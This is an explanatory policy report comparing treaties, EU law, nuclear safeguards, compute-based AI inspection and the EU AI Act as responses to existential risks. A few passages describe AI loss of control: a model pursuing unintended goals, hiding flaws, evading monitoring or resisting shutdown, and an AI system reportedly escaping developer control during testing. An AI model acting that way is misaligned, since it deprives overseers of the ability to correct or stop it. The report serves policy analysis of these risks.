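# Global policies for existential risks from AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, and the role of the European Union and other institutions

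## What existential risks are, and who can make policy on them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part covers outcomes that people would survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Global catastrophic risk is broader and covers any event that could do serious harm across the world, whether or not humanity later recovers. Forecasters often set the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI), climate change and nuclear weapons are the man-made dangers most often discussed under both headings, usually alongside engineered pandemics.

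In December 2022, Congress added definitions of "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" to the *Domestic Security* title of the U.S. Code. The law limits existential risk to human extinction, which is narrower than the usual academic definition. Global catastrophic risk covers events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. The law also requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on these risks every ten years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at the policy institute RAND assessed six threats for the government, including AI, climate change and nuclear war.

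The difference between the two terms affects where money and effort should go. Suppose a nuclear war between India and Pakistan starves two billion people. That would be the worst disaster in history, but most of humanity would survive it. Food reserves and plans for restoring government would therefore save a great many lives, and the survivors could change their policy on nuclear weapons. If AI systems escaped human control for good, nobody could correct the policy afterwards. Almost all the useful work would have to be done beforehand, when no such event had yet shown that the danger was real.

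The philosopher Derek Parfit used the same distinction in 1984 to argue that a disaster that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would end the species. *How to save the world*, a handbook by Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues from the European Leadership Network (a charity that works on security policy), reports Parfit's argument but points out that it is practically impossible to predict how bad a given catastrophe would become, or what would make it end in extinction. This is a fair objection for nuclear war and climate change, where much would depend on what the survivors did. Some researchers therefore study the two kinds of risk together, as in *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, an article in *BMJ Global Health*.

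### Three routes to catastrophe

A nuclear war would first kill people in and around the targets through blast, heat and radiation. Kinninmont and colleagues estimate the toll of a full-scale war in the hundreds of millions. Many more could die later and far from the fighting. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight, lowering temperatures and causing harvests to fail. Even countries that had taken no part in the war would run short of food. A 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, which the handbook cites, suggested that two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and five billion after one between Russia and the United States, though such figures depend on contested assumptions about the fires. Radiation would also weaken survivors' immune systems just as hospitals and governments were breaking down.

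Climate change does its damage gradually, through heat, drought, rising seas and the spread of disease. In Europe, according to the same handbook, droughts affected about 4% of forests and 5% of grassland in an average year between 2000 and 2022, and warmer weather has let many disease-carrying species move north and uphill. These losses are serious but far short of extinction. They could become much worse if warming passes tipping points, beyond which parts of the climate system, such as ice sheets, keep changing even if the warming stops. Finally, as habitable land and water run short, states may fight over what remains, and some of them have nuclear weapons. Such conflict is arguably the most likely way for warming to become a global catastrophe, and it is also the hardest part to model.

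AI can go wrong in at least three ways. People may misuse it, for instance to learn how to build a pathogen. A critical system that relies on AI may fail. Kinninmont and colleagues give the example of software that wrongly reports an incoming nuclear attack. Operators may also lose control of an AI system, so that it acts against their intentions and they can no longer reliably correct or stop it. Developers train a model by rewarding certain results, and the model may come to pursue something other than what they meant. They can notice this in a weak model and retrain it, but a more capable one might hide the problem or resist being switched off.

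Measures against one danger can also increase another. A country that builds nuclear power stations to cut its emissions acquires technology it could use in a secret weapons programme. Governments that fear losing a race in AI may put its demand for electricity ahead of their climate targets.

### Which instruments bind, and whom

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and its enforcement depends on its terms. Some treaties provide for inspectors, and a few send disputes to a court, but the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Otherwise, the injured parties can suspend their own obligations or retaliate. Many treaties also let states withdraw. A party to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) can do so on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme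 interests at risk.

A resolution of the United Nations Security Council can bind a state that objects to it. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council can order sanctions or authorise force, although it relies on member states to carry them out. Many resolutions only make recommendations, which are not binding. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. These are also the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, so the states with the largest arsenals can veto binding measures against themselves.

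EU law reaches further into national life. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), or TFEU, is one of the EU's two main treaties. Under its Article 288, a regulation applies directly to governments, companies and individuals in every member state, without needing a national law. A directive requires each state to achieve a result but lets national authorities choose how. Recommendations are not binding. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can take a government that breaks the rules to the Court of Justice. Article 299 makes the Commission's fines on companies enforceable under national civil procedure.

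The EU adopts economic sanctions in two steps. Member governments first agree on a foreign-policy decision, normally by unanimity. Under Article 215 of the TFEU, ministers then adopt the trade or financial measures by a qualified majority, on a joint proposal from the Commission and the High Representative, who runs the EU's foreign policy. They only have to inform the European Parliament. The measures bind people and firms under EU jurisdiction, who must stop the trade or freeze the assets, and national authorities pursue those who do not comply. The measures place no new legal duty on a targeted foreign government, and the economic harm may or may not change its conduct.

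A political declaration has no legal force. In January 2022 the five nuclear powers of the NPT jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but the statement created no duty that a court could enforce. Governments choose declarations when they want to move quickly or cannot agree on obligations, and the main consequence for a state that breaks one is damage to its reputation.

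Technical standards, which look the least political of these instruments, are specifications for tasks such as testing software or measuring a factory's emissions. Standards bodies write them largely with experts from industry. A standard is voluntary until a law or a contract refers to it, as EU product law routinely does. A company that follows a standard officially recognised by the EU is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. The engineers on the standards committee may therefore decide much of what the law means in practice.

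### How the EU decides

The EU's treaties do not mention existential risk or give the EU a general power to protect humanity from it. The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it, and under Article 4 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (TEU), all other powers remain with them. Articles 3 to 6 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) sort the EU's powers by subject. The EU alone has power over trade policy. It shares power with the member states over the internal market, the environment and energy, where they may legislate only to the extent that the EU has not. In civil protection, which includes preparing for disasters, the EU may support and coordinate what the member states do but may not harmonise their laws.

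Most EU laws pass through the ordinary legislative procedure, set out in Article 294. The Commission proposes a text, which the directly elected Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of one minister from each government, must then agree on in up to three readings. At the second reading, Parliament can defeat the law by a majority of all its members. The Council votes by qualified majority, which takes 55% of the member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four states, and an abstention counts as a vote against. According to the Council's *Qualified majority* page, about 80% of EU legislation passes by qualified majority. The Council can amend the Commission's proposal only by unanimity, with some exceptions, mainly in the late stages, and this strengthens the Commission's position.

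| Risk | Measure | Treaty basis | Who proposes | Who votes | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Rules for AI systems and models on the EU market | Art. 114 TFEU | Commission | Parliament and Council | Majority of votes cast in Parliament at first reading; qualified majority in the Council |
| Climate change | Emission limits and trade in emission permits | Art. 192(1) TFEU | Commission | Parliament and Council | As for AI |
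| Climate change | Mainly fiscal measures, such as a carbon tax; measures that significantly affect a state's energy mix | Art. 192(2) TFEU | Commission | Council, after consulting Parliament | Unanimity |
| Nuclear weapons | Common diplomatic positions | Arts. 24, 30 and 31 TEU | A member state or the High Representative | Council or European Council | Unanimity, with narrow exceptions |
| Nuclear weapons | Economic sanctions | Art. 215 TFEU, after a decision under the TEU | Commission and High Representative together | Council | Qualified majority, once the foreign-policy decision has passed |
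| Nuclear weapons | Records of civil nuclear material | Art. 79 Euratom Treaty | Commission | Council | Qualified majority |
| Nuclear weapons and military AI | National arsenals and armed forces | Art. 4(2) TEU | National governments | National institutions | No EU vote |

Article 114 of the TFEU lets the EU align national laws so that goods and services can move freely, and it is the main basis of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's proposals on health and safety must start from a high level of protection and take account of new scientific facts. A state that wants to keep stricter rules, for example to protect the environment, must notify the Commission, which has six months to approve or reject them. The article does not cover taxation, and any measure based on it must actually serve the internal market. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down a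 ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did nothing for trade. A law whose sole purpose was to prevent human extinction would probably have trouble passing that test, which helps explain why the EU regulates AI largely as a product.

For climate policy, the form of a measure can decide how the Council votes on it. The EU's market in emission permits rests on Article 192(1) of the TFEU (Stiftung Umweltenergierecht, 2026), so ministers have been able to adopt and amend it by qualified majority. A carbon tax with much the same effect on prices would need every government's consent, because Article 192(2) requires unanimity for provisions "primarily of a fiscal nature". It also requires unanimity for measures that significantly affect a state's choice of energy sources. Poland relied on that clause to challenge a reform of the permit market, but lost in 2018, when the Court of Justice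 confined the clause to measures whose main aim is to change the energy mix. The Council could move these subjects to majority voting, but only by a unanimous decision. In 2019 the Commission pressed for such a change on climate-related taxes (EU Monitor, *Annexes to COM(2019)177*, 2019).

Nuclear diplomacy falls under the common foreign and security policy. Article 31 of the TEU generally requires unanimity for decisions in this area and rules out legislation. A government that abstains with a formal declaration need not apply the decision but must not obstruct it. If the states that do this make up at least a third of the members and a third of the EU's population, the decision is not adopted. The Council may use a qualified majority in a few cases, such as carrying out something it has already decided, but even then one government can stop the vote by citing vital reasons of national policy.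 Qualified majority voting is not allowed for decisions with military or defence implications. Parliament holds two debates a year on the policy and may ask questions, and the Court of Justice has almost no jurisdiction over it.

Civil nuclear material is covered by a separate treaty, which set up the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957. Under Article 79 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Commission requires operators to keep records that account for their uranium and plutonium, and sets the detailed rules in a regulation that the Council approves. In a 2019 paper, the Commission acknowledges that Parliament has a weaker position here than in ordinary lawmaking (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2019)177*, 2019). Euratom's inspectors can check a power station's fuel, but under Article 84 of the treaty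 they cannot check material that a state is processing, or has processed, for defence.

That exemption matters most to France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons. Article 4(2) of the TEU makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State", so the EU cannot change the size of the French arsenal or the conditions for its use. For the same reason, EU legislation largely cannot cover military AI, and the AI Act excludes it. Yet the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) lists AI in military decision-making among five of the biggest risks facing humanity.

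People who agree that these dangers are grave still disagree about which policy instruments to rely on. Supporters of inspected treaties think states will give up a dangerous technology only if someone can check that their rivals have done so too. Advocates of market regulation would let companies, including foreign ones, sell in a large market, above all the EU's, only if they follow its safety rules. Others prefer pledges that each state writes for itself, because they believe wide participation and regular review will achieve more than strict duties that few states accept. Those who trust deterrence rely on the strongest powers, and expect fear of retaliation and bargains among rivals to keep the peace. Campaigners for prohibition want to outlaw anything they consider too dangerous for anyone to possess, even if the states that possess it refuse at first to sign the ban. Professional risk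 managers working on preparedness assume that prevention will sometimes fail, and plan for the warnings, food and emergency services people would then need.

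## The case for binding treaties with inspectors

Supporters of inspected treaties argue that verification, meaning any way for the parties to an agreement to check that the others comply, matters most between states that do not trust each other. Two rival states might both be safer if neither had a certain weapon, but both keep it because each fears the other would secretly do so. Promises do little to help, because a state that meant to cheat would make the same promise. But if each government knows that inspectors would discover cheating in time for it to respond, it can give up the weapon at less risk, and its rival has less to gain by cheating.

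Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat. Suppose a state would gain G by cheating undetected and lose L if inspectors caught it, which they do with probability p. The state benefits from cheating on average only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so inspection deters it when p is above G/(G + L). If the gain is 3 and the loss is 9, the chance of detection must be above 25%. If the loss is only 1, the chance must be above 75%, and if nobody punishes cheats, even perfect detection does not deter them. Nuclear inspection, the main model for such treaties, has a much better record on detection than on punishment.

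### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers promise, in Article VI, to pursue disarmament. All parties may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Under the treaty, nobody inspects the nuclear powers' arsenals to check whether they are disarming.

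The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, carries out the inspections and related accounting, together known as safeguards. A state first declares its nuclear sites, their designs and the material they hold. Inspectors check each building against its drawings, since an undeclared pipe could carry material away. Under the original rules, a state could submit a new plant's design as late as about 180 days before the plant received nuclear material. A later version, modified Code 3.1, requires the design as soon as the government decides to build.

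The next step is accountancy. Operators measure what enters and leaves, and at the end of each period they take stock:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

A plant that starts with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg should have 550 kg left. If it has only 548 kg, the missing 2 kg may be stuck in the pipes, may be a measurement error, or may have been diverted to make a weapon. To judge such a gap, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make one nuclear weapon. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For uranium it depends on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) and 75 kg in uranium below that level. Some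 physicists think these amounts are too high, because a skilled designer could make a weapon with less.

Accounting alone cannot rule out diversion at a very large plant. If a factory handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors also seal containers so that nobody can open them without leaving a trace, and install cameras that record movements between visits. As long as the seals are intact and the cameras have run without a gap, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements. They call this continuity of knowledge. If it is lost, they have to find and measure the material again.

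During visits, inspectors count items, measure radiation and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. For highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month, because these are the materials a state could turn into a weapon fastest. Yeni Safak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports figures that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, gave the Security Council. In one year, inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field at more than 1,400 facilities, and the agency drew conclusions for 179 states.

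These measures mainly cover what a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA and its members responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a state reports on more activities, such as making the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and admits inspectors to more places at short notice. Without it, the agency can often confirm that declared material is still in peaceful use, but it has much weaker grounds for concluding that the state is hiding nothing.

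If the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its obligations, the agency's Statute requires the Board to tell the Security Council. In practice the Board has wide discretion over when to report, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, points out. The Council can then order sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoes them. Inspectors can raise the chance of detection, but any penalty depends on politics among the great powers.

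### Two inspectorates in Europe

The Commission's Euratom inspectors inspect civil nuclear sites across the EU, from fuel factories to the plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. They check whether operators use nuclear material as declared, while the IAEA checks whether a state has diverted it to weapons. The Commission also checks operators' nuclear material accounts and sends the required reports to the IAEA. The two bodies often inspect together and share equipment, but each reaches its own conclusions. In France, Euratom covers all civil nuclear material, while the IAEA inspects only sites it selects from a list the French government offers.

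Under Article 83 of the Euratom Treaty, the Commission can also punish an operator directly, without asking the Security Council. It can take away nuclear material or place a company under outside administration for up to four months. Euratom therefore combines inspection with a credible penalty, which supporters of inspected treaties want everywhere, but it has done so among states that already trust one another and share a court.

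### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties to the NPT normally meet every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, like those of 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the failure largely to one sentence in the draft saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because there was no consensus.

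By then the draft had shrunk from 13 pages to eight. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The United Nations lists passages that negotiators cut or weakened, including a promise not to use nuclear weapons first and references to a successor to New START (the US-Russian arms treaty that had just expired) and to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament, along with the Iran war.

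The treaty remains in force, and its inspections continue, since they do not depend on a conference document. But Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that they were wrong to expect other countries to meet their commitments while neglecting their own. The next conference is in 2031.

### The Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was a harder test of inspection. Iran agreed to limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the UN, the EU and the United States lifted sanctions. China, France, Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom also took part. The deal was a political agreement rather than a treaty, although the Security Council endorsed it. The EU's High Representative had led the diplomacy since 2006 and, under *Annex IV* from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, became coordinator of the Joint Commission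 that oversaw the deal.

The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* sets out the terms Iran accepted. For ten years, Iran could run only 5,060 centrifuges, all of an early type, and it put more than 13,000 others into storage under IAEA monitoring. For 15 years, it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it. It also had to remove the core of its Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium for weapons. Inspectors would monitor uranium mines and mills for 25 years and centrifuge factories for 20, and Iran would apply the Additional Protocol.

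The cap on enrichment mattered because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment there are about 26, and at 60% there is fewer than one, so little work remains to reach the roughly 90% typical of weapons. According to EEAS's *Nuclear Agreement*, the deal cut Iran's stock of enriched uranium by about 90% and lengthened its breakout time, the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb, from about two months to at least a year. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of verifying the deal and the Additional Protocol in Iran at only €10.4 million a year.

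In May 2018 the United States left the deal and restored its sanctions. The EU wanted to keep trading with Iran, but most large European companies left rather than risk American penalties. From July 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits step by step, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The High Representative could convene the parties and propose compromises, but could not replace the business Iran had lost to the threat of American sanctions. Years of talks on an American return to the deal failed.

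The deal also had an unusual penalty known as snapback. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to continue the sanctions relief. Any permanent member could veto that, so the veto, which normally protects a state from sanctions, could be used to restore them. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process on 28 August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China dispute that this was valid. The EU also restored its own nuclear sanctions.

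By then, war had interrupted the inspections. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear facilities. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA (2025) reported in November that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites, but Iran ended the agreement on inspections that month. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

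The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) shows how little the inspectors could still see. Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities, but the inspectors had recently visited only those at the Bushehr power station. They did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they had been due to visit just as the first war began. Satellite images had shown vehicles near the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but could not show what was inside.

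The agency estimates that when the war began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. More than 200 kg may remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. As of November 2026, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed facilities. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, according to Murphy's (2026) *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. This does not prove that Iran has diverted the uranium, but nobody outside Iran can rule it out.

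The Board took 15 months to act on its own finding. It put off the referral in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026, each time giving Iran another chance to cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). On 9 September 2026 it voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. The EU supported the referral. Russia and China voted against it, which makes action by the Council unlikely, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

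Iran's nuclear chief said in November that the IAEA cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the sites (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). The agency replies that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran could, however, leave the NPT, which would end its duty to accept inspections under the treaty. Its members of parliament have registered ten proposals to leave, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*.

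Supporters of inspected treaties can fairly point out that the inspectors did their job, confirming that Iran had met its initial commitments and later reporting when it exceeded the limits. The deal was working, but it failed when a great power withdrew and nobody could penalize that power for leaving. Inspection alone therefore cannot preserve an agreement that a powerful party no longer wants. The bombing also did harm beyond Iran, because a government that sees inspected sites attacked has less reason to open its own.

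### An inspectorate for AI

Several researchers want to copy this model for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Inspectors would need something physical to check, and most of these researchers have chosen computing power, or "compute". Developers train a frontier model on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies. By contrast, each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

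Belfield's plan resembles nuclear safeguards at almost every step. Developers would notify their government before a large training run. Each advanced chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would track changes of ownership and check a random sample of chips. Data centres would report how they use their chips. To test those reports without learning the content of the chips' work, an auditor could send random chips a cryptographic puzzle. A chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for a secret training run. Inspectors could also visit to look for tampering. An International AI Agency would check that each country enforced such rules and would help to share the benefits of the technology. Countries that did not comply could not import the best chips.

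Whether inspectors could find a secret training run depends largely on how many chips it needs. Belfield describes 10^26 operations as a common threshold for extra scrutiny. A chip such as Nvidia's H100, running at about 40% of its top speed, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The time needed is the number of operations divided by the number of chips times their speed:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

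With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 290 days. The larger cluster, including cooling and other equipment, would draw around 150 megawatts, roughly the average electricity use of a city of 200,000 people. A grid operator or an analyst using satellite images would notice that. The smaller cluster would need about 15 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data centre, but its owner would have to keep it secret for most of a year. Newer chips are several times faster, so both runs would take less time.

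### When the same capability needs less compute

The most serious objection is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. If that rate continued, much smaller clusters would soon be enough for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

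| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5 days | 48 days | 16 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 19 hours | 8 days | 80 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3 hours | 32 hours | 13 days |

An inspectorate that looked only for training runs above a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Belfield concedes that large algorithmic gains, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for the plan.

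Regulators could lower the threshold each year, but they would have to monitor many more companies and universities. Belfield expects the threshold to rise instead, so that it covers only the few largest systems. That would keep monitoring manageable but let developers reproduce capabilities that had worried governments a few years earlier.

Inspectors would do better to count chips than single training runs. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since finding a better method takes many experiments. Running millions of copies of a finished model also takes a lot of chips. A developer with a tenth of its rivals' chips would therefore probably reach new capabilities later, even if it could copy old ones with little compute. Inspectors who tracked the world's large stocks of chips could slow a secret project and give governments some warning. They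 could not assure governments that anyone with less than a fixed quantity is harmless, as nuclear inspectors try to do.

### How far AI resembles uranium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses across the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, so a ban or strict quota on AI would have a far higher economic cost. Supporters reply that they want to inspect only the largest projects, and that nuclear technology also has civil uses, which the NPT protects.

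AI is also digital, so a thief can copy a trained model in full and leave the original in place, which is impossible with plutonium. Counting chips would not help inspectors find a stolen model, so an inspectorate would also have to require strong security at AI companies. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 could reliably defend against criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone the intelligence service of a major state.

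Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. This difference is a smaller obstacle to inspection than secrecy, because safeguards inspectors already visit privately owned plants and Belfield expects frontier regulation to involve only five to ten large companies. A study by Ding, included in Hatz's review, found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. An inspector in an AI data centre might likewise learn valuable secrets. The cryptographic puzzles would reveal less, but an agency would still need people on site to check that the chips were genuine.

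Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima left no doubt that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. For a few years after the bombing, the great powers seriously discussed international control. In 1946 the United States offered, in the Baruch Plan, to hand its nuclear technology to an international body that would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused because, according to Boudreaux and colleagues (summarised by Hatz), it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping other states from getting the bomb.

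The same suspicion could prevent an AI treaty. If a scheme let the United States and its allies decide who may buy advanced chips, China would probably see it much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad agreement is likely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance in AI would be and what each would gain from restraint.

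## Regulating through a large market: the EU's law on advanced AI

An international inspectorate for AI would need the consent of the United States and China. Supporters of market regulation think the EU can act without their consent. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and a company that sells to them must follow EU law wherever it has its headquarters. A developer in California or Hangzhou that refuses loses its European customers, so it has a commercial reason to comply as long as those customers are worth more to it than the safety duties cost.

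This reasoning applies particularly well to AI models. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer normally sells the same one everywhere. When it fixes a flaw to satisfy European regulators, users elsewhere usually benefit too. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology and security, made a similar argument on Finnish radio and television in August 2026. She said that international companies take EU rules into account and that Europe therefore helps to set the standards for AI, as Cakirtekin reported in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026).

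The weakness of this approach is that market rules apply mainly to what a company sells, but an AI system could escape its developer's control during testing, months before anyone can buy it. This happened on a small scale in 2026, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's law covers it.

### One model's path through the AI Act

Suppose an American company plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on 10 trillion tokens, which are short fragments of text. A common rule of thumb gives the computing work involved:

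operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Belfield's plan for an inspectorate, and 10,000 of the H100 chips in that example would reach it in about 29 days. Legislators chose compute because developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

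The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the category because of its abilities or number of users. This power will matter more as better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

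Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model of its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, partly through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. Providers that let anyone download such a model for free have the same four duties.

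These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. For models that were already on the market, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires companies to assess systemic risks but does not specify how. Independent experts filled in the detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Companies may sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk.

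The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: a model helping someone to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that providers must address.

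A signatory first writes a framework in which it defines levels of risk and states which it will accept. For each new model, it then runs tests, estimates how likely and how severe each kind of harm would be, and compares the result with its framework. For biological weapons, testers might measure how much the model helps a novice to plan laboratory work. For loss of control, they might check whether the model evades monitoring or resists being switched off. If the risk is too high, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. When it releases the model, it sends a report on these steps to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

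Signatories also accept deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They have two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The Code lets each company that signs it set its own limit of acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge a limit that seems too lenient, but no law states what probability of a catastrophe is too high. Regulators of nuclear power stations and aircraft usually set such figures themselves, but they have decades of accident data to work from, which nobody has for frontier AI.

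OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral are among the Code's signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the original list. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and find their own way to prove that they do.

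### From questions to fines

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". If these fail, the Commission can use several formal powers that it has had since 2 August 2026.

| Step | Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | 91 | Demand documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it, through an interface or with access to the source code |
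| Corrective order | 93 | Tell the company to comply with the Act or reduce a serious systemic risk |
| Market restriction | 93 | Tell the company to limit, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission does not have to take every step in order. For instance, it can fine a company for a misleading answer without first evaluating the model. The company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

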